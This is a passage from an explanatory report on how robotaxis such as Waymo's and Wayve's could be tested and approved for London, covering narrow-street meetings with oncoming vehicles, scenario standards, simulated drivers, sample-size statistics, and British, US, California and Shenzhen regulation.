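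In *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, gave a different reason for the visits described in Koopman. He said the cars had been collecting data and now avoided the street because they had enough. He added that a real service would not send many cars there. That is probably true of one cul-de-sac, but the company cannot keep its taxis off every street where two vehicles might meet.

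### What Waymo and Wayve offer as evidence

Waymo supports its claims about London mainly with its general record. Its London page cites 17 years of experience, hundreds of millions of miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo adds that its system learns to anticipate what other road users will do, the skill that narrow streets test most. The crash figures on the same page would not include standoffs, as explained earlier.

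Waymo's work in London is more relevant. Carroll reported that human drivers had covered "tens of thousands of miles" on the city's roads before the software took over, and that Waymo used those miles to train the software in a simulated London. Such a simulation could include thousands of meetings with oncoming vehicles between rows of parked cars. To support a claim about how its car handles them, Waymo would have to publish how many there were, how the simulated drivers reacted and how often its car reversed. Koopman also reports that the car can send a question to a remote operator in an unusual situation, so Waymo would need to count separately the meetings the car resolved without help.

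The Irish Times describes a ride in a Wayve Mustang Mach-E that went past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament, through pedestrian crossings and construction zones, while the safety driver's hands rested on his lap. That is good evidence that the car can handle busy central streets, but the article doesn't mention meeting an oncoming vehicle on a one-lane road. Because every Wayve taxi has a safety driver, the company could count how many times its taxis have been in that situation since September, and how many times the driver took over.

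## Testing meetings on narrow streets and other unusual manoeuvres

Testers can stage a meeting between a robotaxi and a van hundreds of times, in a simulator or on a track, rather than wait for one in ordinary traffic. They can change the street and the other driver between runs. The other driver is hard to reproduce, because drivers on a narrow street react to what the self-driving car does. A pedestrian dummy in a rain test can follow a fixed path, but a narrow-street test without the other driver's reactions leaves out most of what makes the meeting difficult.

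### From a sentence to a set of tests

Testers first describe the situation in words. For example, *Text2Scenario* (2025), which describes a method for generating simulator tests from text, lists a "narrow road with oncoming traffic" where the car needs precise positioning and may have to yield. That description covers thousands of different meetings, so testers next list what can vary and give each item a range. They then pick one value from each range to produce a test they can run. Engineers call these three stages functional, logical and concrete scenarios.

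The ranges below are illustrations for residential London streets and a self-driving car 2.1 metres wide.

| What varies | Range | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Free width between parked vehicles | 2.7 to 4.5 m | One car fits throughout; two cannot pass safely |
| Distance from the car back to a meeting gap | 5 to 60 m | Sets how far the car may have to reverse |
| Distance from the other vehicle back to a gap | 5 to 60 m | Helps to settle who should reverse |
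| Other driver's assertiveness | Reverses at once; waits up to a minute first; never reverses; keeps coming | Changes what the car should do |
| Vehicles behind the car | 0 to 3 | Makes it harder for the car to reverse |
| Cyclists | None; one behind the car; one passing the oncoming vehicle | A person may be in the car's path |
| Slope | Up to 10%, uphill or downhill | Drivers should give way to those coming uphill |
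| Light | Day; dusk; night with oncoming headlights | Affects what the cameras can detect |

Each test also needs an expected result, which depends on the test's values. If the car is 10 metres from a gap and the van is 50 metres from one, the car should normally reverse. If two vehicles are behind the car, however, the van should reverse instead, because the yielding cost that Aoki and Rajkumar propose, with the weights used earlier, rises to 60 for the car, compared with 50 for the van.

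Testers should take the ranges from measurements of real streets and record which values occur together. For example, residential streets probably have more parked cars at night, so night tests should have fewer gaps between them than day tests. If testers pick each value independently, too many of the night tests will have easy meetings.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. If the width, the two distances and the slope each have five values, assertiveness and the vehicles behind have four each, and cyclists and light have three each, there are 90,000 combinations, which would take 3,000 hours to test at two minutes each. Testers can instead draw values at random, in proportion to how often they occur in service, which can show how often the car fails. They can also search deliberately for hard cases, which usually finds faults sooner.

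### What the standards cover

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes this process from the safety objective to the final evaluation. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, which makes harm more likely or more severe. Its annexes cover ways to vary parameters, random testing within constraints, and how to judge whether there is enough traffic data to set the ranges.

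The 2022 standard applies only to limited-access highways, however, and excludes traffic flow. For both reasons, it does not cover a robotaxi that blocks a residential street without touching anything. Testers can still use the same process for narrow streets, but they have to add their own measures of delay.

A newer ISO standard with the same main title, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34505, 2025), explains how to turn a scenario into a test case by adding the objective, inputs, steps, test platform and pass or fail criteria. Under the standard, testers also compare the test they ran with the one they specified. This check is useful on a narrow street, where a driver told to keep approaching the self-driving car may lose their nerve and stop.

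Neither standard lists the meetings that every car must handle. The French government's transport directorate, DGITM (2025), recommends testing all systems in about ten "essential" scenarios, and recommends methods that lead to a few dozen more. The UN regulation leaves more of the choice to the company. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the company's safety concept must describe how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations. A van coming the other way is foreseeable in London, so a company whose scenarios leave this out should have to explain why.

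### Why a replay cannot test negotiation

The simplest oncoming driver is a replay of movements recorded on a real road.

There are good reasons to test against replays of recorded traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its software among simulated drivers who react, but tests it against replays so that the simulated drivers' errors don't affect the score. Replays are also repeatable. Zhang and colleagues chose them for their narrow-road planner so that they could attribute every collision to the planner. *DriveE2E* (2025), another benchmark that uses replays, lists the realism of recorded paths as an advantage and the other vehicles' failure to react as a limitation.

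When two vehicles meet on a narrow street, that limitation can produce both false failures and false passes. Suppose the human driver in the recording reversed into a gap and a van drove past. If the self-driving car waits for the van to reverse instead, the replayed van drives straight into it. The test records a collision, although a real van driver would have stopped.

False passes are harder to notice. In another recording, the van driver waited ten seconds and then reversed. In the replay, the van reverses after ten seconds even if the self-driving car has crept forward in a way that would have made a real driver stop and wait. The car then passes as if it had negotiated who yields, although the van would have reversed whatever the car did.

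Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, took 2,636 recorded scenes and gave the self-driving car a feasible path that differed from the one in the recording. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, at least one collided with the car in 83 per cent of scenes. The researchers had picked paths that would cause conflict, so the share would be lower in ordinary driving. But when vehicles meet on a one-lane street, almost any difference in who yields causes a conflict.

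Replays can still test the steps of a meeting that do not depend on the other driver's response. They can show whether the car detects that two vehicles won't fit, whether it keeps the gap behind it in memory, and whether its first move stays the same with a new software release.

### Simulated drivers who react

A simulated driver can react only in the ways that its designers or its training allow. A common type uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. In nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving software, these vehicles follow the centre line of their lane, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). A driver of this type could stop for an oncoming car but could not pull into a gap or back up to let it pass. The benchmark's pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because its developers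 considered their behaviour too hard to model.

Other simulated drivers learn from recordings of real traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used these for the vehicles most likely to interact with the test car. Their spacing and paths were closer to those in real traffic than those of the formula-based drivers, and their rate of collisions with the test car was 1.45 per cent, compared with 2.33 per cent.

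The choice of simulated driver can also change which planning software looks best. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that when Hagedorn and colleagues replaced formula-based drivers with learned ones, the ranking of the planners changed. The formula-based drivers had made many planners look better than they were.

A learned model that drives simulated traffic may still respond poorly to a car it does not control. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested six such models. The best caused about 0.14 collisions with the self-driving car per scene, compared with 0.98 for replayed traffic. The rate was only 0.01 when the same model also controlled the self-driving car, because it could coordinate both sides of each encounter. A developer who tests the model only when it controls every vehicle could greatly overestimate how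 well the simulated traffic handles meeting a separately controlled car.

The scenes in that test also lasted only eight seconds after the self-driving car left its recorded path. That is too short for a car to reverse 30 metres to let a van pass, which takes over half a minute. Before relying on simulated drivers for narrow streets, a company should film a few hundred real meetings and check that its simulated drivers reverse about as often as the real ones, and after waiting about as long.

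### Human drivers on a track

Track tests with people provide the best evidence of how the car negotiates with others, because people can misread the car, lose patience or wave it through. The vehicles move slowly, and testers can use foam blocks in place of parked cars.

Testers should recruit ordinary drivers, including some who drive vans for a living, and not tell them how the software decides who yields. To cover the whole range of assertiveness, they can ask some drivers to hurry and others not to reverse unless the self-driving car does. A test with only polite drivers would have missed how Zhang and colleagues' planner responded to an aggressive volunteer in trials with model cars. The planner turned into the gap nose first, then moved in deeper as the volunteer kept coming.

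Drivers also learn how the car behaves, so each should meet it only a few times in the main test. It is worth running a separate test with repeated meetings to see whether drivers start to take advantage of a car that always backs up, since local van drivers may meet the same fleet every day.

### When the oncoming vehicle also drives itself

Wayve, Waymo and Baidu are all driving in London, so a self-driving car may meet another one on a narrow street. Two cars with the same software are fairly easy to test, because one company owns both. Testers should include meetings in which the two cars are in identical situations, with each the same distance from a gap and nobody behind either. They should also let each run continue for several minutes, in case both cars keep reversing and meeting again.

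Cars of different makes are harder to test together in a simulator, because each company would have to give its software to a competitor or to a test centre that both trust. On a track, the companies only need to bring their cars. Three companies make six pairings, including those between two cars of the same make, and a software update by one company makes the results for three of these pairings out of date.

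Cars of different makes can get stuck in the same way as two copies of one program, for example if both wait ten seconds and then reverse. Small errors in a car's estimate of its own position can also cause a deadlock. Under Aoki and Rajkumar's rules, a vehicle already inside the shared stretch of road has priority over one outside it. If two cars face each other across the entrance and each wrongly calculates that it is outside, each may wait for the other to go first. Testers should therefore add realistic errors to each car's position estimate.

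### What to measure

A single pass rate hides too much, so testers should record at least the following for every run.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Any contact, including mirrors, and any contact that only the other driver prevented |
| Clearance | Smallest distance to a vehicle and, separately, to a person |
| Time to resolve | From when neither vehicle can continue forwards until both have left the narrow stretch |
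| Distance reversed | Metres reversed by each vehicle, against the shortest distance that would have worked |
| Traffic blocked | Waiting time added up over all the other vehicles |
| Takeovers | Each time the safety driver takes control, with the reason |
| Remote assistance | Each question the car sends and each instruction it receives |

Collisions that the other driver prevented belong in the first row because ISO's 2022 standard defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated driving system prevents it. For example, the car has failed if it reverses towards a cyclist who has to jump clear, even though nobody is hurt.

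The measures can conflict. A car that rushes into a gap saves ten seconds but may leave only 5 centimetres beside a parked van. Blocked traffic also differs from time to resolve, because a 40-second meeting delays nobody else on an empty street but delays three vehicles waiting behind the car by a total of 120 seconds.

How closely the car copies a human driver is a poor measure of how well it drives. According to the 2026 paper that reports Hagedorn's result, scores based on similarity to a recording are biased against software that does not imitate people. On a narrow street, the recorded driver may have used a gap on the left when one on the right was just as good. Testers should compare the car's times and clearances with those of competent and careful drivers, without requiring it to follow the same path.

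### Scoring well without solving the problem

A self-driving car that never reverses can still get through most meetings on narrow streets. Suppose testers run 100 meetings. In 50, the other driver should reverse and does. In the other 50, the self-driving car should reverse but stays put, and 40 of the other drivers lose patience and reverse instead. The company could report that the car got through 90 per cent of meetings without a collision, takeover or remote assistance, even though it reversed in none of the 50 meetings where it should have.

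To expose a car that always waits for the other driver to reverse, testers should decide before each run which vehicle ought to yield, and report the runs where the car should yield separately from those where the other vehicle should. They should also include drivers who cannot reverse, such as a lorry driver with a queue behind. A car that always reverses has the opposite fault, which testers can detect by measuring how far it reverses when the other vehicle should have yielded.

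A company can also keep a clean record by routing its cars around narrow streets or declining pick-ups there. On a track, testers can prevent this by starting the car halfway down the street. For a fleet in service, the company should publish how many meetings per thousand miles its cars have, compared with ordinary taxis in the area, and how many trips it diverted or refused because of a narrow street.

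### How many runs are enough

The 96 per cent success rate of the narrow-road planner, SM-NR, in the scene with one large gap came from 24 successes in 25 runs, which leaves a lot of room for luck. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the binomial distribution gives an exact 95 per cent interval. The lower end is the value of p at which 24 or more successes would have only a 2.5 per cent chance:

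25p²⁴(1 − p) + p²⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.80

The upper end is the value at which 24 or fewer successes would have a 2.5 per cent chance:

1 − p²⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.999

The true success rate could therefore be from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent. P2EG, which came second with 22 successes, has an interval from 69 to 97 per cent, so that scene alone does not show which planner is better.

To support a claim of 99 per cent success at 95 per cent confidence, the car needs enough successes in a row that a car with a 99 per cent success rate would manage it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

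0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 runs without a failure, close to the 300 that the rule of three gives. The runs would take about 25 hours on a track, at five minutes each including the time to reset the street. Most companies can afford that much track time.

However, a car can be better than the claim requires and still fail this test. One that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Testers could allow one failure if they ran 473 meetings. They have to set the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, since a company that keeps adding runs until the figures look good could eventually pass by luck.

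Repeating the same simulated meeting 299 times may add no information, because the same inputs can produce the same result every time. Runs with the same driver are not fully independent either. Suppose the results of any two meetings with the same driver have a correlation of 0.1. By the correction used earlier for storms, 300 meetings split evenly among ten drivers give about as much information as 77 independent ones, while 300 split among 60 drivers give about as much as 214. Testers should therefore recruit many drivers for a few runs each.

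A pass also applies to the whole mix of meetings and may be weak evidence of how the car handles a rare kind. If a cyclist is behind the car in 5 per cent of runs, 299 runs include about 15 such meetings. Even if the car fails none of those 15, its failure rate with a cyclist behind could be as high as 18 per cent.

The required success rate depends on the consequences of a failure. At a 99 per cent success rate, a fleet of 100 taxis with ten meetings each per day would get stuck ten times a day, which residents would soon notice. If a failure means hitting a person, a 1 per cent failure rate is far too high. Supporting a success rate of 99.99 per cent takes 29,956 runs without a failure. That many runs are possible only in simulation, where the result depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

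No regulator has set these numbers. A European Commission proposal of April 2026 for guidance on the UN regulation encourages companies to justify how many scenarios they choose but removes references to statistical methods for judging sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Companies can still calculate and publish an interval.

### Searching for hard cases

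Most random tests cover meetings that the car handles easily. Suppose the car fails only when the street is under 2.9 metres wide and the gap is more than 40 metres behind, which happens in 1 per cent of meetings. A hundred random runs would have a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault.

A search uses each result to choose the next test. If the car's smallest clearance was 30 centimetres on one street and 20 on a slightly narrower one, the next test uses an even narrower street. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) automates this with reinforcement learning. A program learns by trial and error how to change the traffic and other conditions around a simulated car during the drive to create critical scenarios.

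Real failures are also a good starting point for tests. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) groups records of past failures and generates new scenarios from the groups. In one generated scenario, cones narrow and shift the lanes at a junction, so a car turning left passes closer than usual to the cross traffic and another vehicle hits it. Testers could develop a similar set of meetings from the London stand-off near Tower Bridge.

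The share of failures in a search is not a failure rate. If a search finds the fault after 20 runs and then fails the car in 30 of the next 50, the figure of 60 per cent mostly shows how well the search works. Testers can estimate a rate from hard cases only if they know how common those cases are. Suppose hard meetings make up 2 per cent of those in service. The testers run 300 of them at random and the car fails 30, then run 300 ordinary meetings without a failure. The estimated overall rate is:

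0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

Even so, these results are consistent with a rate of up to about 1 per cent in ordinary meetings, so the overall rate could be several times higher than the estimate.

A search can also produce meetings that nobody could resolve, such as one where a van accelerates into the self-driving car after the car has stopped. Zhang, Peng and colleagues aimed to keep only conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably have avoided, and checked the scenes by hand. Testers on narrow streets should likewise keep only conflicts that the self-driving car could reasonably have avoided, and check them by hand. Once the company has fixed a fault, it should keep the failed cases as permanent tests and run a new search, because software can learn to handle the old cases without improving on similar ones.

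### Reversing at night in the rain

A car that handles each condition separately can still fail when several occur together. Testing every combination takes many runs, so engineers often use pairwise testing, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Seven factors with three values each have 2,187 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

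With four factors that have two values each, five tests are enough:

| Test | Direction | Light | Weather | Rear camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forwards | Day | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | Forwards | Night | Rain | Wet |
| 3 | Reverse | Day | Rain | Wet |
| 4 | Reverse | Night | Dry | Wet |
| 5 | Reverse | Night | Rain | Clear |

These tests will trigger any fault that needs only two of the conditions, such as software that cannot reverse with a wet camera. They leave out 11 of the 16 combinations, including reversing at night in rain with a wet rear camera. A car that can cope with any three of those conditions but not all four passes every test in the table.

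Testers can fix this without adding a test, because one run with all four difficult conditions and four runs with one difficult condition each also cover every pair. In general, they should start with the combinations that worry them most and let a program fill in the remaining pairs. They also need to run each combination more than once, since a single run shows little about how often the car fails in it.

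The car's grip matters less here than at 30 mph, because at 1.5 metres per second, with the delay and friction assumed earlier, the car stops within about 1 metre even on a wet road. Detecting what is behind the car matters much more. A cyclist riding towards the back of the car at 4 metres per second covers 3.5 metres while the car stops, so the car has to detect the cyclist from at least 4.5 metres away, in the dark and through drops on the lens.

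If the car cannot clean its rear camera and has no other sensor with a good view behind, it should stay where it is, let the other driver reverse if possible, and otherwise ask for help. Testers should give credit for refusing to reverse only if the view is too poor to do so safely. Each run therefore needs a matching run with a clean lens, in which the car has to reverse.

### A three-point turn, an ambulance and a worker's signals

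In a three-point turn, the main things to vary are the width of the road, the height of the kerbs, and the distance and speed of traffic from each side. Testers record the number of moves the car makes, the time it spends across the road and any contact with the kerb. They should also place a pedestrian on the pavement, where the back of the car may swing over the kerb. If the car detects a problem halfway through, it should finish the turn or return to its side of the road before stopping, because stopping where it is would block both directions. It should stay where it is only if moving would endanger someone.

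To test how a car responds to an ambulance, testers vary the direction the ambulance comes from, whether its siren is on, how much traffic there is and how far away the next wide place is. The best measure is how many seconds the car delays the ambulance compared with an empty street. Pulling over and stopping works well on a wide road, but on a street with 3.2 metres between parked cars it blocks an ambulance coming from behind, so the car should drive on to the next gap. Replayed traffic is a poor choice here too, because an ambulance driver changes course in response to the car.

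A road worker may signal the car to stop, go or back up, with a hand or a sign, from either side of the road. Testers should include signals that contradict a traffic light, and a pedestrian who waves to a friend rather than to the car. They should count moving on a "stop" signal separately from waiting on a "go", because the first error is much more dangerous. A car that never moves would make no dangerous errors, so at least half of the runs should require it to go. A real person should play the worker, so that they can repeat or change the signal when the car hesitates. The car should move at walking pace, with a safety driver ready to brake.

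## Approval, staged release and limits on service

A company whose car has passed tests like these still needs permission to carry passengers without a safety driver. British regulators examine the evidence beforehand, US federal regulators act mainly after something has gone wrong, and California does both. None of them appears to have published a rainfall intensity that a car must cope with, or a test in which it must reverse for an oncoming van.

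### The British standard

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally. "Legally" means that the risk of a traffic offence is acceptably low. To judge safety, the minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, these principles should aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall.

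The principles are still in draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposed ten in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS. No final version appears to be public as of early December, and most of the Act does not take effect until late 2027.

Two of the draft principles cover weather. Cars should adapt their driving to road and weather conditions, and they should stay within their design limits, with a strategy for when they might exceed them. Another principle, relevant to narrow streets, is that cars should behave in a way other road users understand and signal their intentions clearly. A car arguably fails to meet this principle if it stays stopped in front of a van until the driver gives way.

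The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and decided against it. For some years, British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and local police records are not always reliable. Collision figures also become available only after the cars are on the road. These are good reasons not to set one crash rate for a whole fleet, but weaker reasons not to set a pass mark for a track test, because a company can repeat the test hundreds of times before anyone rides in the car.

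Without numbers, a lot depends on what "careful and competent" means. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves vehicles, have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. Examiners already mark learners on how they deal with oncoming traffic, so the framework could add evidence of how self-driving cars handle meeting other vehicles on narrow streets. But nobody can assume that software that reverses well once could do it again in drizzle, as an examiner reasonably can with a learner.

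### What a company must show for a pilot

Until the Act is fully in force, companies can apply to run driverless pilots. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes the permissions they need. A special order exempts the car from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended, and the minister lists the car as self-driving. A passenger service also needs a permit. Applications opened on 15 May 2026, but Popa reported in September that no one had yet used this route, and no permit appears to have been issued since.

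Britain's VCA assesses the driving by auditing how the company develops and tests its software, reviewing the company's safety case, and carrying out spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The spot tests are mainly meant to check the company's own evidence.

In its application, the company describes the weather its cars are designed to drive in as part of the operational design domain. If it writes only "light rain", the VCA has no limit to test against. The VCA could ask for a figure in millimetres per hour and then run its spot tests just below and just above it. Meetings between vehicles on narrow streets would be covered by the scenarios in the safety case, but the guidance does not list any scenarios that every company must include.

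The guidance allows remote staff only to advise the car, which matters a lot both in heavy rain and on narrow streets. In the Atlanta flood, the passenger said a Waymo agent reversed her car out of the water. In a British pilot, the agent could tell the car to back up, but the car would have to reverse on its own.

After launch, the company must report a collision within 24 hours. It must also report any failure to reach a safe stop and any suspension of the service, and send regular reports on uncompleted trips. Those reports would reveal many of the storms and standoffs that crash records miss, if the department publishes them. The company must give the VCA advance notice of some software changes, and it can lose the special order if it breaks the conditions.

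### Transport for London's one decision

The DVSA grants passenger permits on the minister's behalf, but it cannot grant one in London without the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026), a government official, explains that a national body provides consistency and expertise, while local authorities judge the effects on their streets. Connick adds that there are no plans to change these roles.

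The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the government to give the licensing power to TfL. It points out that TfL gets only one chance to influence a permit, and that TfL has not said when it will publish its guidance on consent. techUK, a trade body with members in the industry, replies that local consent works best when it aligns with the national framework.

The national agencies are probably better equipped to judge whether a car can brake in rain, and TfL knows more about which streets jam. If TfL decides only once, it has to consent before the company has evidence for the later stages of a release. Short permits would help, because TfL would have to consent to each new one. Pilot permits will probably last no more than 12 to 18 months, although the regulations allow up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert.

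None of this applies to cars with safety drivers. Companies can test them under a voluntary code of practice, without a special permit, and Wayve's taxis run under ordinary minicab licences. The reporting rules are therefore lightest at the stage that produces most of the early evidence about London.

### The United Nations, Washington and Shenzhen

The UN regulation takes much the same approach as the British pilot scheme, which borrows from its draft. A manufacturer must have a safety management system and a safety case, and the authorities also evaluate its test methods. In June, the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The manufacturer describes its own weather limits and chooses its own scenarios, so if it describes either poorly, all the evidence that follows can be weaker.

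The American federal government does not test how well a car drives itself before it goes on sale or into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and press for a recall. NHTSA looks at a car's performance in bad weather after a failure, as in Waymo's flood recall. A standoff on a narrow street would probably never lead to a recall, because a recall requires a safety risk and a blocked street is mostly a nuisance.

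A recall can also end sooner than a state's restrictions. An analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee describes a crash in which a car from the Chinese company Pony.ai hit barriers in the road after its software switched itself off. NHTSA accepted the company's code fix as a sufficient remedy for the three recalled vehicles. California later gave the company its permit back but required a safety driver.

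Shenzhen, in southern China, has had its own law on self-driving cars since 2022. It defines a fully automated car as one that can drive in every road environment a human driver can manage. Such a car may drive with nobody at the wheel only in areas and on roads that the traffic police have designated. The definition seems to include storms and narrow lanes, but the law leaves the technical requirements to separate standards. The police can keep driverless cars out of narrow lanes by not designating those lanes, but restricting where the cars drive does not prevent them from being caught in heavy rain.

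### California's permits and the freeway order

A driverless taxi company in California needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. In November 2025, the DMV let Waymo expand across the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission, answered in August.

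Weather limits are part of the operational design domain that the DMV approves. In 2021, the DMV announced permits that allowed Cruise to operate without a driver in "light rain" and Waymo to operate with a safety driver in "rain". The announcement gave no rainfall rate for either term.

Under new state rules from April 2026, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, Sierra Daily News reports. This could keep a fleet out of a flooding district if the officials act early enough, but a car already surrounded by water may not be able to leave safely.

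The DMV has confirmed the freeway ban described earlier. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, it said it had restricted Waymo on 11 November because the company's driverless vehicles "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the construction-zone incident to 5 November and the attempt to pass the highway patrol to 6 November. The order became public on 17 November.

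To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The published accounts do not mention how many tests are required. News reports differ on whether Waymo can still test on the state's freeways with a person at the wheel. CBS News reports that the company will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, while Engadget mentions such tests only outside California.

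The order is a useful model for weather limits. The DMV acted even though, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone. It withdrew permission for one type of road and left the rest of the service running. A regulator could withdraw permission for heavy rain in the same way.

The order may also matter in Britain. An applicant for a passenger permit must be "of good repute", and the regulators may consider whether another authority has modified or suspended the applicant's permits. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, met Waymo the week after the order to discuss its London trials, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

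### A safety case for Willesden

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in Willesden, a district of north-west London with busy main roads and terraced streets full of parked cars. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, expects that one system may have several operational design domains, each with its own list of things the car must be able to do and equipment that must be working. The example below has four domains. The company and the figures are invented.

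| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Permitted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads: drives at up to 30 mph at least as safely as careful and competent drivers | Track and simulator tests; supervised driving on every permitted street; crash record from other cities | Most of the crash record is American; serious crashes are too rare to count locally | Driverless, day and night, on streets where two vehicles can pass |
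| Moderate rain (up to 10 mm per hour): detects a pedestrian in dark clothes in time to stop | Sprinkler tests checked against natural rain; supervised driving on 20 separate wet days | Spray from lorries; dirt on the sensors after hours of rain | Driverless on the same streets, at up to 20 mph |
| Heavy rain (10 to 20 mm per hour): does the same, and keeps out of deep water | Night tests under sprinklers; staged floods; supervised driving in six storms | Six storms are very few; drains may block in new places | Safety driver only |
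| Narrow-street meetings on dry roads: reverses when it should and touches nothing | Track meetings with 60 human drivers; a log of every supervised meeting | Cyclists behind the car; local drivers who learn that it gives way | Driverless by day on surveyed streets; safety driver at night |

The permit covers only the conditions in the table. The car may not carry passengers in rain above 20 millimetres per hour or use a narrow street in any rain, even if it has passed the rain tests and the narrow-street tests separately.

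A driverless car that sets out in dry weather can meet a cloudburst ten minutes later, so the company needs some evidence about heavy rain before it can offer even a dry-weather service. The car must pass the earlier tests of parking safely when rain starts mid-trip, though it does not have to complete the trip in heavy rain. Similarly, roadworks could divert a car from a main road into a narrow street, so even a car that is not allowed to use narrow streets needs a safe way out of one.

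The equipment lists let the car enforce the limits itself. If the washer on the rear camera fails, the car should lose its permission for rain and narrow streets but could continue on wide, dry roads. If a forward camera fails, the car should end the trip.

A reviewer should check whether each piece of evidence supports the row it is in. The last of the draft safety principles would help, because it says comparisons with human drivers should come from comparable locations and circumstances. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons "risk masking important differences" between conditions. An American fleet average gives some support to the first row, very little to the second and third, and none to the fourth.

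### Moving from one stage to the next

Waymo's chief product officer told Koopman that the company plans to start its London service in a small area with a few cars and then expand slowly. A staged release should also limit the conditions in which the cars drive. The company and the regulator should agree beforehand on the rules for moving to the next stage and for withdrawing. The numbers here are again illustrative.

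| Stage | Service in Willesden | Advance when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety driver in every car, in up to 20 mm of rain per hour | 50,000 dry miles without a takeover to prevent a collision; all dry-road and parking tests passed | The driver has to prevent the car from hitting a person |
| 2 | 20 driverless cars, dry weather, wider streets | Six months without a collision that a careful driver would have avoided; every car caught by rain parked safely | One such collision, or too many blocked lanes in a week |
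| 3 | Driverless in moderate rain; separately, driverless on narrow streets by day | The same record in each new condition, over at least 20 wet days or 1,000 meetings | As in stage 2, but only for the condition concerned |
| 4 | Driverless in heavy rain; separately, on narrow streets at night | Yearly review | As in stage 3, or one entry into deep water |

Supervised cars should keep driving in the rain while the driverless ones work in dry weather. Otherwise, the company would finish stage 2 with no new evidence for stage 3.

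A single serious event justifies withdrawal, but blocked lanes need a threshold. Suppose the company and TfL accept one blocked lane per 1,000 trips. A fleet making 3,500 trips a week would then be expected to block a lane 3.5 times a week. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of nine or more blockages in a week at that rate is about 1 per cent, so a trigger of nine would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the true rate tripled, the chance of reaching nine in a given week would be 72 per cent. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but would more often interrupt a service that is performing as agreed.

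Returning to service needs a rule too, because the DMV says the November freeway incidents happened despite the corrective actions taken after similar incidents in May. After a withdrawal, the company should identify the cause, pass the failed test and new variations on it, and then repeat a period with safety drivers in the relevant condition. After a software update that changes perception or planning, the company should at least repeat the tests.

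### How much proof to demand

The Department for Transport argues against requiring more than careful and competent driving, because a higher standard would delay self-driving cars and the reduction in crashes that it expects from them. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure. techUK goes further and says that some of the London Assembly's concerns do not take full account of "the proven nature of this technology".

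However, the public bears the risk while companies gather proof that their cars are safe, and that includes people who haven't chosen to ride in one, such as cyclists on Willesden High Road. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles need to "be held to a higher standard". Some respondents to the British government's call for evidence also thought the careful and competent standard was too low. Research by DG Cities, cited in the consultation, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, so a stricter standard might not slow the cars' adoption as much as the department fears.

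Both sides tend to argue about the service as a whole. Suppose a fleet would drive 10 million miles a year, 1 per cent of them in heavy rain. Human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and four in heavy rain. The fleet has one per million miles in ordinary conditions, but nobody knows whether its rate in heavy rain is two or 20.

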